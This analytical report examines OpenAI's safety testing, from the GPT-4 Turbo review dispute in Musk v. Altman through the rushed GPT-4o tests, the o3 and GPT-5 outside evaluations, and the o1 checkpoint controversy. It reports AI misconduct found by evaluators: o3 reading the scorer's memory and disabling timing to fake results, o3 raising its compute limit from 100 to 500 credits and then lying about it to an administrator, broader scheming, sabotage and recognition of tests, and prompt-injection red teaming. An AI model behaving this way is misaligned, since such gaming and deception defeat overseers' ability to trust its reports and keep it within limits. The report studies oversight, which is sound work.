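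Most likely, Altman's statement was false and the model went to the board anyway. Murati's reported testimony doesn't establish how thorough the review was or whether the board finished it before the launch. If the board received the model late and rushed the review, someone could object to that, but none of the witnesses did.

### Schizer's opinion

Molo made this claim while questioning David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits. Courts let experts give opinions on facts they have not checked. The lawyer asks the expert to assume that certain events happened and say what would follow. The opinion applies to the case only if the lawyer separately proves that those events happened.

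Schizer assumed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and had misled people about whether it needed one. He said that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model later proved safe. AIChief quotes him as saying, "What matters is the process issue." This is a sensible view of what a board should tolerate, but Schizer did not know what Altman had said to Murati or what the Deployment Safety Board had done. His answer assumed that the model had skipped its review, so it does not confirm that it did.

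If Murati's account is correct, half of what Molo asked Schizer to suppose did not happen, though the other half, the false statement, may well have. Schizer's opinion would probably still hold in a weaker form, because the false statement alone would violate the candor he expected of a chief executive. He estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 on the case so far, which is a reason to treat his judgment with some caution.

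### What the witnesses stood to gain

Murati left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs Thinking Machines Lab, a competitor, so damage to Altman's reputation could help her. But other parts of her testimony did little to help Musk. According to Reuters' report in The Standard, she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully. She thought the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" without him. She did not present herself as a safety campaigner, and Peters quotes her calling her criticism of Altman "completely management related". She also volunteered that the model got its review, which a witness seeking revenge would be unlikely to do.

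Sutskever had a large financial reason to keep quiet in 2023. He held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when the board fired Altman, according to Heath, and a crisis at the company put that money at risk. He soon withdrew his support for the dismissal because, he said in his deposition, he expected OpenAI to be destroyed if Altman stayed away. He was not retracting what was in the memos. McCauley had a reason to defend the dismissal, because she had voted for it and then lost her seat. Altman had the most to lose, because Musk was asking the court to remove him from his job.

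Musk had a clear interest in the lawsuit. He launched xAI about a year and a half before he sued, and in 2025 he made an unsolicited $97 billion offer for control of OpenAI. OpenAI argued that Musk sued to hurt a rival. His record as a defender of safety was also attacked. He tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026).

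None of this bears directly on GPT-4 Turbo, since Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and did not witness the exchange. His interest matters because his lawyers chose which incidents to put before the jury and how to describe them, and they claimed more about this one than their best witness did.

### What the verdict decided

On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who agreed and dismissed the case. *Elon Musk loses his case against Sam Altman* (Field, 2026) reports that the statute of limitations barred the claims that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. The claim that Microsoft had helped with the breach failed with the charitable trust claim.

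The jury therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission (Fortune, 2026), and it had even less reason to rule on a safety review. Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers at the start that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The reviews came into the case as evidence about Altman's honesty and OpenAI's priorities. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) quotes her later remark that the trial would depend on whom the jurors believed, but they could decide the case without choosing whether to believe Murati or Altman.

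The jury's question also concerned a period before the 2023 argument over GPT-4 Turbo. Jurors had to consider whether Musk knew of the alleged wrongs more than three years before he sued. According to the technology site devtake, the cutoff dates for the three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022.

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury made no such finding. It never reached OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" after trying to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said he would appeal. Even if the appeal succeeds, a new trial would be about OpenAI's duties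 as a charity, and no court would have to decide whether GPT-4 Turbo needed the board's approval.

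## The week of testing before GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, six months after it announced GPT-4 Turbo, and had published the Preparedness Framework in between. Two months after the launch, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the framework's tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a launch date its leaders had already set. OpenAI agreed that the tests took a week but denied that this was too little time.

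### The employees' complaint

The Post's article, which the Sun Journal also published in full, relied mainly on three people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. They said members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the tests. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party in San Francisco before testing had begun. One of the three said the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", and added, "We basically failed at the process."

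The invitations alone prove little, since companies plan parties in advance and can cancel them. But whoever sent the invitations evidently did not expect the test results to change the release date.

According to the Post, employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and nobody in its report described a test that the model had failed. Many were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new procedure as an afterthought on the first big occasion to use it. Rosie Campbell's later testimony about India raised a similar concern, as she worried more about the precedent than about the model.

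The Post also quoted two former employees by name. Their remarks make a rushed launch more believable, but neither was describing this week. William Saunders, a research engineer, had noticed "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates, but he resigned in February 2024, before the tests. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems far more capable than today's, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) quotes more of Leike's sentence, which referred to "the past years".

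### How the Preparedness team planned the week

A representative of OpenAI's Preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, gave the Post the most detailed account and described how the team had prepared.

In April the representative realized that time would be tight and agreed on a fallback plan with the company's leaders, including Mira Murati. If the tests produced an alarming result, OpenAI would release an older version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

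A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so it could start "the moment we have the model". It also scheduled human evaluators in different cities to be ready to run tests, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyze the results.

These preparations count in OpenAI's favor. A team that has rehearsed its tests and hired its evaluators can do more in a week than one starting from nothing. The fallback also takes some of the sting out of the story about the party, since OpenAI could have kept the date and celebrated a different version of the model. (How far tests of an earlier version can stand in for tests of the final one is a separate dispute, which became sharper in 2025.)

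Still, the fallback could work only if someone recognized an alarming result before May 13. Dry runs speed up testing, but they help much less with investigating a strange result, which requires people to read transcripts, repeat the test and argue about what it means. Much of that work belonged to the Safety Advisory Group, which already knew it would have to hurry. If the schedule did damage, it was probably by rushing this work.

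The representative said a week was enough to complete the tests and denied skimping on them, but acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it". The representative added that afterward the team said, "Let's not do it again."

Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. This does not quite contradict the representative, who largely agreed with employees' complaints that the testing was rushed, because OpenAI may well have rushed the tests without leaving any out. Held also said OpenAI had committed to giving the process more time in future, which matches the promise in its 2024 list of safety practices.

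The Preparedness Framework set no minimum testing time, so a week of testing broke no rule. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organization, objected more broadly in the Post that outsiders had no meaningful assurance that companies followed their internal policies or backed them with credible methods. At the time, OpenAI had not yet published GPT-4o's detailed results. In its launch announcement, it had said only that the model did not score above medium in any risk category.

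### The months of outside red teaming

Held also pointed to "extensive internal and external" tests. OpenAI later published its answers to an international questionnaire as the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). It wrote that it had worked with more than 100 outside red teamers before launching GPT-4o, and that they had access to versions of the model "for several months before deployment".

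The dates in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) do not support this statement for the May launch. The red teamers worked from early March to late June, which was about ten weeks before the release and more than a month after it. OpenAI's launch announcement gave the number of outside experts as more than 70, which suggests that some of the 100 joined later. The statement fits better if "deployment" means the release of the new voice mode, which OpenAI held back in May.

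Most of this red teaming focused on voice. It began with 10 people trying early checkpoints that took in sound and text, and ended with 65 people talking to the model through an iPhone app. OpenAI asked the testers to look especially for risks from spoken input and output. In testing, for instance, the model occasionally imitated the user's voice when it answered, and OpenAI built a filter to cut off such replies. The version released in May produced only text.

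Red teaming mainly checks whether a model's safeguards hold, while the Preparedness tests measure how much the model could help someone cause a catastrophe. A model could pass one kind of test and fail the other, so months of red teaming cannot make up for a hurried week of capability evaluations. Counting the red teaming, however, OpenAI tested GPT-4o for longer than a week.

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it ran the capability evaluations throughout training and development, "including a final sweep before model launch", so even these did not all fall in that week. The week in the Post's report was most likely the final sweep, which would also explain how the team had an earlier, tested version to fall back on.

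### The results

OpenAI published the system card on August 8, 2024, almost three months after the launch and four weeks after the Post's report. The Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the results and recommended these scores:

| Category | Test | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 172 tasks from hacking competitions, with ten attempts at each | Solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones | Low |
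| Biological threats | Experts and novices answered questions about creating a threat, using the internet, GPT-4o or a version trained not to refuse | Too little extra help to reach medium | Low |
| Model autonomy | 100 trials of tasks needed for copying itself and gathering resources | Completed some steps but never a whole task | Low |
| Persuasion | Articles and chatbots on political topics, compared with articles by professional writers | No more persuasive overall, but ahead in 3 of 12 cases | Medium, by a small margin |

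A model's overall score is its highest in any category, so GPT-4o counted as medium, and the framework allowed OpenAI to release it.

Another two weeks of testing would have been very unlikely to change the decision on cybersecurity and autonomy. GPT-4o would have had to go from failing nearly everything beyond high-school level to breaking into well-defended systems without help. OpenAI also did more to draw out the model's abilities in these areas than the Alignment Research Center could with GPT-4. It used custom training where relevant, and in the cybersecurity tests it gave the model hacking tools and up to 30 rounds of using them per attempt.

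Two independent organizations supported the low score for autonomy. METR gave the model 86 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and research, and found no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4. Apollo Research tested whether the model could scheme, which it defined as gaming its overseers to achieve a goal, and thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. Apollo described its efforts to draw out the model's abilities as modest. Both organizations tested the model only after the text version was public, so their findings help assess the score but not how carefully OpenAI decided to launch.

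Persuasion was closer to a boundary, the one between low and medium. OpenAI ran a separate study for voice, with more than 3,800 participants in American states with safe Senate races. Audio clips from the model shifted people's political preferences 78% as much as clips made by humans, and conversations with it shifted them 65% as much as conversations with another person. When OpenAI surveyed the participants again a week later, the effect had almost disappeared. Voice therefore scored low. A study with a one-week follow-up could hardly fit inside a one-week round of testing, so OpenAI must have gathered at least some of the published evidence before or after that round.

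### Nine days and a second look at persuasion

The Wall Street Journal returned to the launch in an article of September 27, 2024, linked by Slashdot (*Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*, 2024). According to a summary by Beebom, a technology site, the Journal reported that researchers had nine days for their safety evaluations, worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check the results. Altman wanted the model out before Google's annual developer conference. Later work found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's own standard for persuasion.

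Four days later, in the Fortune article *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled*, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) confirmed aspects of this timeline with several sources of their own. One source also gave the figure of nine days and said that the safety teams had pleaded with Murati for more time. Murati had sometimes delayed launches for the safety teams before, over the objections of the commercial teams. This time she told the safety teams that the date could not change. OpenAI had scheduled its event for May 13, the day before Google's conference opened.

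The difference between seven days and nine hardly matters, and the reporters may have counted from different starting points. Some of the same people may also have talked to all three publications, which would make the agreement between the reports weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI told Fortune that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. That is hard to reconcile with its own representative's account that the team was already planning in April around a date that left too little time.

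The accounts conflict on whether the team finished testing. The representative told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests. According to Kahn and colleagues, the testing was "not entirely concluded or verified" at launch, and the safety team had made only a preliminary assessment that the model was safe. The most likely explanation is that the team had run most or all of the tests but had not finished checking the results, which would also fit the Journal's account.

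OpenAI may have come closest to breaking its own rules here, because the framework made release depend on a model's score, and an unverified score may not be enough. But the framework did not specify how certain a score had to be. OpenAI told Fortune that it had followed "a deliberate and empirical safety process" and determined that the model, rated medium for persuasion, was safe to deploy. The system card does not give the date of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

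The finding on persuasion is potentially more serious, since a high score would have blocked the release. Fortune's source said that after the launch, a safety researcher told colleagues GPT-4o might be high risk for persuasion. OpenAI did not deny that later tests had produced higher ratings, but it attributed them to a methodological flaw and said they did not reflect the model's actual risk.

OpenAI could well be right that the later tests were flawed. A high score would mean that GPT-4o could sway a whole country, but in the published tests it was about as persuasive as a professional's article, and its voice was less persuasive than a person's. An error in the later tests is more likely than the first tests having missed such a large ability.

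However, OpenAI did not explain the flaw to Fortune, and the system card's section on persuasion mentions no higher rating. According to Beebom's summary, researchers worked on a fix after the release. That would be odd if only the tests were at fault, though the fix may have been to the tests. With more time before the launch, the team might have had this argument while it could still affect the decision.

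OpenAI also defended itself in Fortune by saying that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely since May. This is some evidence that the medium score was right, but OpenAI could not have had this evidence on May 13.

Kahn and colleagues also reported a quarrel over o1, OpenAI's next major release, which came four months after GPT-4o. Some employees thought the model was too inconsistent and not safe enough, and one source said Altman wanted it out quickly to impress investors. In a statement OpenAI provided, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, who sat on the board's safety committee, said the o1 release had "demonstrated rigorous evaluations". Neither side told Fortune how many days OpenAI had spent testing o1, so their accounts do not show whether the company kept its promise of more time.

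### The claim in court

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. They say that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, encouraged his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls the case the first of its kind against OpenAI.

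As part of their argument, the Raines claim that Altman moved up the launch deadline to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). According to Tech Policy Press, they also allege that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming. Fortune reported, however, that Murati turned the safety teams down. She may have had no choice if Altman had fixed the date, but the Raines would have to prove that.

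The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the Raines' lawyers at Edelson PC, sets out what the plaintiffs intend to prove. Much of its material on testing, including the remark about the party and the representative's word "squeezed", comes from the Post and therefore does not corroborate the Post's report. The Raines make claims about matters beyond their own knowledge "upon information and belief", the standard legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet show. They also accuse Altman of "deliberately bypassing critical safety protocols", which goes well beyond the Post's description of a team that hurried through the protocol.

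Some of the supporting details are weak. The lawyers present Saunders's criticism as revealed after the rushed launch, without mentioning that he had left OpenAI months before the launch. They also say the launch led Ilya Sutskever to leave, which he did a day later. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, wrote that the Raines expected to show a jury that a top safety researcher had quit over GPT-4o, and Gizmodo identified the researcher as Sutskever. But Sutskever had stayed away from the company since Altman's return in November 2023, according to the Post, so he had other reasons to leave.

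Later plaintiffs made a stronger claim. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* describes several November 2025 complaints alleging that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June over the death of a 24-year-old, makes the same claim, as does its *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from the same month. The Post had not reported that anyone planned months of these tests, and the framework did not require that much testing. The lawyers may have been thinking of GPT-4's six months.

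In the week before the launch, the Preparedness team tested whether GPT-4o could help with weapons or hacking, act independently, or change political opinions. Even six months of those tests might not have shown how it would respond to a suicidal teenager over months of conversation. To link the launch schedule to Adam Raine's death, his parents would need to show that OpenAI also rushed or dropped tests of how the model handled such conversations. They would also have to account for the time between the launch and his death. He began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, and his parents also blame changes that OpenAI made to the model's written instructions in May 2024 and February 2025.

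The Raines have a better argument about the kind of testing OpenAI did. In August 2025, OpenAI published new test scores for GPT-4o in the system card for its later model GPT-5. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly every time on single prompts, but 73.5% of the time in conversations with several turns. The Raines infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

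That inference is probably too strong. Most phases of the outside red teaming included multi-turn conversations, and the subjects included self-harm, although the testers concentrated on voice and some worked after the launch. But the drop in the score is large, and it suggests a problem that more days of single-prompt testing would not have fixed. OpenAI also reported in its August 2024 system card that some early testers had used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." It called these instances apparently benign and said they needed further study.

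Coverage of these lawsuits mentions no ruling on whether OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's testing. In a similar case against Character.AI, another chatbot company, a judge allowed most of the family's claims to proceed, so the plaintiffs suing OpenAI may get far enough to demand internal documents. Those documents could show when the Safety Advisory Group saw the final results and what the later tests of persuasion found.

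## The 2025 report that testing had fallen from months to days

On April 11, 2025, eleven months after the hurried week before GPT-4o, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. All eight of its sources were OpenAI employees or outside testers, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Five days later, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Several outside organizations tested the models before release. Published accounts of that testing make the newspaper's claims easier to check than the earlier claims about GPT-4o.

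### What the testers said

The newspaper's sources said that testers had six months to examine GPT-4. For recent models, staff and outside groups had "just days" to finish evaluations, instead of the usual several months. OpenAI hoped to release o3 as early as the following week, which left some testers less than a week, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. The sources also complained that OpenAI was putting fewer resources into testing and less time into reducing risks, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

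One person who knew o3's testing well told the newspaper, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important," and called the haste reckless. The person's closeness to the work gives this opinion weight, but they were expressing a fear about what might happen and did not name a test that OpenAI had dropped or that o3 had failed.

Another source said that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. If that is right, a week of the same work would have missed them. But it may have taken two months because nobody had tested such a model before and testers had to work out what to look for.

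Some of the coverage exaggerated the report. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported researchers as saying that OpenAI no longer rigorously tests for risks such as biological weapons. But OpenAI (2025) described four sets of biology tests in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, and ran them on versions trained not to refuse. The original newspaper report made a narrower criticism, about fine-tuning on specialized data. That criticism and the one about testing checkpoints are separate disputes.

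### Whether the comparison is fair

GPT-4's six months included some ordinary product development as well as testing. Fortune (2023) described them as a period of fine-tuning for safety and ease of use. The "days" in the 2025 report are the time that particular testers had with a nearly finished model.

OpenAI also tested o3 before the final days, running evaluations throughout training and on intermediate versions. It finished with an automated round on the versions it was considering for release. GPT-4 was tested for six months in total, but its last version was tested for only days. OpenAI's reported replies gave no total for o3.

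GPT-4 was also a new and much more capable base model, whereas reasoning models arrived in quick succession. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of the organization's work, includes its assessments of o1-preview in September 2024, o1 in December and o3 the following April. If OpenAI had tested each of them for six months, one after another, it would have released far fewer models. It also had less need to, because a team can rerun a test built for one model on the next.

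This argument works well if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, but o3 was a big step. In OpenAI's tests, it solved 59% of the professional-level hacking challenges when given 12 attempts at each. Less than a year earlier, GPT-4o had solved 1% of the professional-level challenges in a similar set, with 10 attempts at each.

OpenAI also wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The ability to give that help would have put o3 at High capability, the threshold at which the 2025 framework requires safeguards before release. In August 2025, OpenAI treated a new model, gpt-5-thinking, as High in biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that it performed about as well as o3, scoring 41.4% on a virology test to o3's 42.0%.

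This suggests that o3 was close to the threshold, where a small error in testing could change the decision. Another week of testing might therefore have mattered more for o3 than for GPT-4o. But this doesn't prove that OpenAI had scored o3 wrongly. The company said it still lacked definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking had reached the threshold and was mainly preparing for later models.

The testers' own comparison is harder to dismiss, because they were describing how much time testers used to get. But OpenAI had already hurried GPT-4o's tests in 2024, so the change did not happen suddenly in 2025. And METR, the nonprofit that measures how well models work on their own, got to test o3 before its release, which was an improvement over GPT-4o, which it had tested only afterward.

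OpenAI had promised in 2024 to allow more testing time before major launches, and o3 was surely a major launch. The company did not say how long its own teams had to test the model, so it is unclear whether it kept that promise.

### The efficiency defense

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the report a few days later, a spokesperson pointed to the newly updated Preparedness Framework. The spokesperson said OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that describing the testing as reduced was not "very fair".

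The spokesperson gave an assurance about quality but did not address the number of days. The point about automation is a better reply because it explains why fewer days might be enough. The system card partly supports it. OpenAI had another model grade many of the answers, and it ran each hacking challenge 16 times, compared with 10 for GPT-4o. It also added a more realistic exercise in which the model had to break into a simulated online shop. At least in hacking, the published tests were more thorough than those for GPT-4o.

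Automation helps less with problems that nobody has thought to test for. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that one of GPT-4's outside testers, Roya Pakzad, had found the model inventing more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. An automated test would have caught this only if someone had already suspected it and written the test in Farsi. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against "blind spots" among the reasons for inviting outside testers. An outside group also gains little from OpenAI's automation if it has to set up its own tests and read the results itself.

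The complaint about resources is harder to judge. Obsolete reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had quietly stepped down as head of the Preparedness team weeks before o3's release, and that OpenAI had spread the team's work across several others. That could mean fewer people were doing the work, or only that it had been reorganized. A former employee told the newsletter that "details about safety procedures were very siloed." If so, the newspaper's sources may have known how little time they had themselves but not how much testing other teams were doing.

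### What outside evaluators had for o3

METR's work on o3 and o4-mini spanned 15 days, according to the system card. That is more than twice the "less than a week" that the newspaper reported for only some testers, but far less than "several months". METR worked with earlier checkpoints. OpenAI shared a selection of its internal test results and helped METR interpret its own results.

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. It was about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini, longer than METR had projected from earlier models. METR did not think o3 posed significant catastrophic risks.

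METR also caught o3 cheating on a task that asks the model to make a piece of graphics-chip code run as fast as possible. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes one attempt in which o3's code searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer and returned it. The code also disabled part of the timing, so that it seemed to finish almost instantly. METR later asked o3 ten times whether this plan was what the user had intended, and o3 answered no each time.

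METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on its general set of software tasks. On a set of AI research tasks, where the model could read the whole scoring program, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one task o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR got these figures from an earlier version of o3 but saw similar results with the released one.

Apollo Research tested o3 and o4-mini for scheming, as it had with GPT-4o. According to its published summary, both models scored lower than o1 but still deceived people and sabotaged tasks when this helped them reach their goals. In one test, a model had a limit of 100 credits of computing time and was told not to change it. The model raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit. Apollo thought such scheming was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

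OpenAI did not say in the system card how many days Apollo or Pattern Labs, a security company, had for testing. Pattern Labs found that o3 could solve 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, and concluded that the model would be only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

The American and British governments' AI institutes also had early access. They had jointly tested o1 and shared their first findings with OpenAI before the model's release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). OpenAI's system card for o3 lists the subjects the institutes were to test, such as hacking and biology, but not what they found.

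None of the named evaluators reported a result that should have stopped the release, but lack of time was not the only limit on their confidence. METR warned that outsiders can give only limited assurances by testing a fully trained model. It saw no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, but such behavior might not show in the model's answers. In 2024, METR had already been unable to put a confident upper limit on o1-preview's abilities. Apollo Research also found it hard to turn its scheming tests into practical advice. One reason, given in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, was that it expected the best models to realize more and more often that they were being tested.

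### What more days buy

Testers who have to hurry can miss things a model is able to do only occasionally, as a hacking exercise in the GPT-5 system card illustrates. The model starts on one computer in a small network and has to gain full control of another. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI system, failed in all 16 of its original attempts. When OpenAI ran the exercise 30 times, the agent succeeded once, and the company attributed the difference to the larger number of attempts.

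Suppose the true success rate is one in 30. The chance of 16 failures in a row is then (29/30)^16, or about 58%, so a tester who stops there will probably report that the system cannot do the task. The chance of seeing no successes is still 36% after 30 attempts and doesn't fall below 5% until 89. Even a rare success can matter because an attacker can keep trying, though it may matter little to a single user.

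OpenAI's point about automation is strongest for extra attempts, which don't necessarily take extra days because a company can run them at the same time on more computers.

Better elicitation usually takes human work. If an engineer spent three days improving the system's tools and instructions, and its success rate rose from one in 30 to one in five, sixteen attempts would miss the ability only about 3% of the time. The GPT-5 results offer slight evidence of a gap between what a model did in testing and what it could do. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved the exercise twice, while gpt-5-thinking never did. OpenAI thought this was probably because gpt-5-thinking typically produced shorter solutions. With a few more days, testers could have pushed gpt-5-thinking to keep working and seen whether it was really worse at hacking.

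Testers also have to check suspicious results. OpenAI's summary of METR's work on o3 mentions a task in which the model successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. METR scored such runs as zero. To find them, it used another model to flag possible cheating in some tasks and looked for implausibly high scores in others. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people had to review the flagged runs. When METR read every run in three groups of tasks, it found far more cheating than the high scores alone had revealed, because many attempts to cheat had failed. It still thought its count might be much too low.

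Finally, a finding is of little use if it comes too late to act on. Before GPT-5's release, two outside groups spent two weeks looking for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or document that can take over a model reading it. They reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable. OpenAI made some fixes before the launch and planned more work on the rest. If the groups had finished the night before the launch, OpenAI would have had to delay the release or go ahead without those fixes.

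### Access to GPT-5 and later models

Outside evaluators got somewhat more time and much better access for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. METR's work lasted three weeks. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said increased access and better methods had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models" and that OpenAI deserved credit for sharing sensitive information. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls the evaluation "a big step forward".

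The main improvement was that OpenAI gave METR more information. With o3, METR had seen the model's private reasoning only indirectly. In a pilot that METR described in June 2025, OpenAI ran METR's cheating detector on 2,752 earlier queries and sent back 25 examples. With GPT-5, METR could read the reasoning directly in some tests. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about whether anything in the model's training might make the results misleading.

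| | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of METR's work | 15 days | 3 weeks | Not given |
| Access to the model's reasoning | 25 examples, through OpenAI | Direct, in some tests | Direct |
| Information from OpenAI | Some internal test results | All the key background METR requested | Answers to a questionnaire, and reports of incidents inside OpenAI |
| Time horizon | About 1.5 hours | About 2 hours 15 minutes | No reliable figure |

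Apollo's access improved too. It had suggested examining o3's internal reasoning to learn more about the risk of deception, and OpenAI let Apollo read GPT-5's reasoning, with a limit on how much it could request. Apollo ran more than 4,600 trials of gpt-5-thinking and found deceptive actions in about 4% of them, compared with 8% for o3. But gpt-5-thinking often reasoned about the purpose of a test, so Apollo could not easily tell whether the model was more honest or just better at recognizing tests and behaving well in them.

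Timing remained a problem despite the extra week. METR was testing for dangers that could arise inside OpenAI, such as a model sabotaging research or being stolen. It pointed out that if it had found a serious risk of this kind, the best time to act would have passed by the time it received access. Even six months of access before the public launch could come too late for these risks if OpenAI's staff were already using the model. METR therefore wanted such assessments to take place before or during training, or to leave a margin for models somewhat more capable than the one tested.

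In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with even fuller access, including the final version, a version with its safety restrictions removed, and the model's unedited reasoning. METR still could not produce a reliable time horizon, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR judged from other evidence, including test scores from OpenAI, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

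OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication and could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat its work as formal oversight.

The pressure on schedules has continued. When OpenAI merged its safety and research teams in 2026, Mark Chen, its chief research officer, wrote to staff that "release cycles have come down greatly", according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. Heidecke left the company that July, having defended its balance between speed and thoroughness in 2025.

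## Testing earlier versions of a model, and testing without fine-tuning

Test results apply only to the version of a model that the testers had. Critics say OpenAI published safety results from checkpoints that differed from the models it released. They also say it rarely tested versions fine-tuned for misuse, though it had promised to in its first Preparedness Framework. Later training and fine-tuning usually make a model more capable, so tests that leave them out tend to understate the danger.

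### The o1 system card

OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, three months after an early version called o1-preview. In the system card, it rated o1 medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy.

The technology analyst Dylan Patel noticed that o1 was worse than o1-preview in many ways on OpenAI's own benchmarks, and he suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model too much or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that OpenAI had run the Preparedness tests on "an earlier checkpoint that does not follow instructions as well", and that the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way". Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* reproduces the exchange.

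An employee had confirmed the main complaint, though only informally, on social media. Roon was not sure why OpenAI had not communicated this better. When someone asked why the company didn't test the current version and revise the card, Roon answered that progress was so rapid that OpenAI had to write more of these cards. Roon also said the tests were meant to certify that models were not dangerous, not to show off what they could do. That is a fair reason not to aim for the highest possible score, but the certification still has to apply to the model that people will use.

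The problem may not have affected every result in the card. Roon's explanation covered the Preparedness tests and some machine-learning engineering benchmarks. Mowshowitz assumed that OpenAI had also used the weaker version to test whether o1 refused harmful requests, but Roon had not said so. METR, too, had an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI disclosed in the card, although Mowshowitz guessed from METR's impressive results that it had tested the final model. The American and British AI safety institutes tested o1 during what NIST, the American institute's parent agency, called "a limited period of pre-deployment access". Mowshowitz hoped they had received the released version.

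On December 11, Mowshowitz sent OpenAI a draft of his article and asked which results were for the released o1 and which were for o1 pro, a more powerful version released with it. He had received no substantive reply when he published the article two days later.

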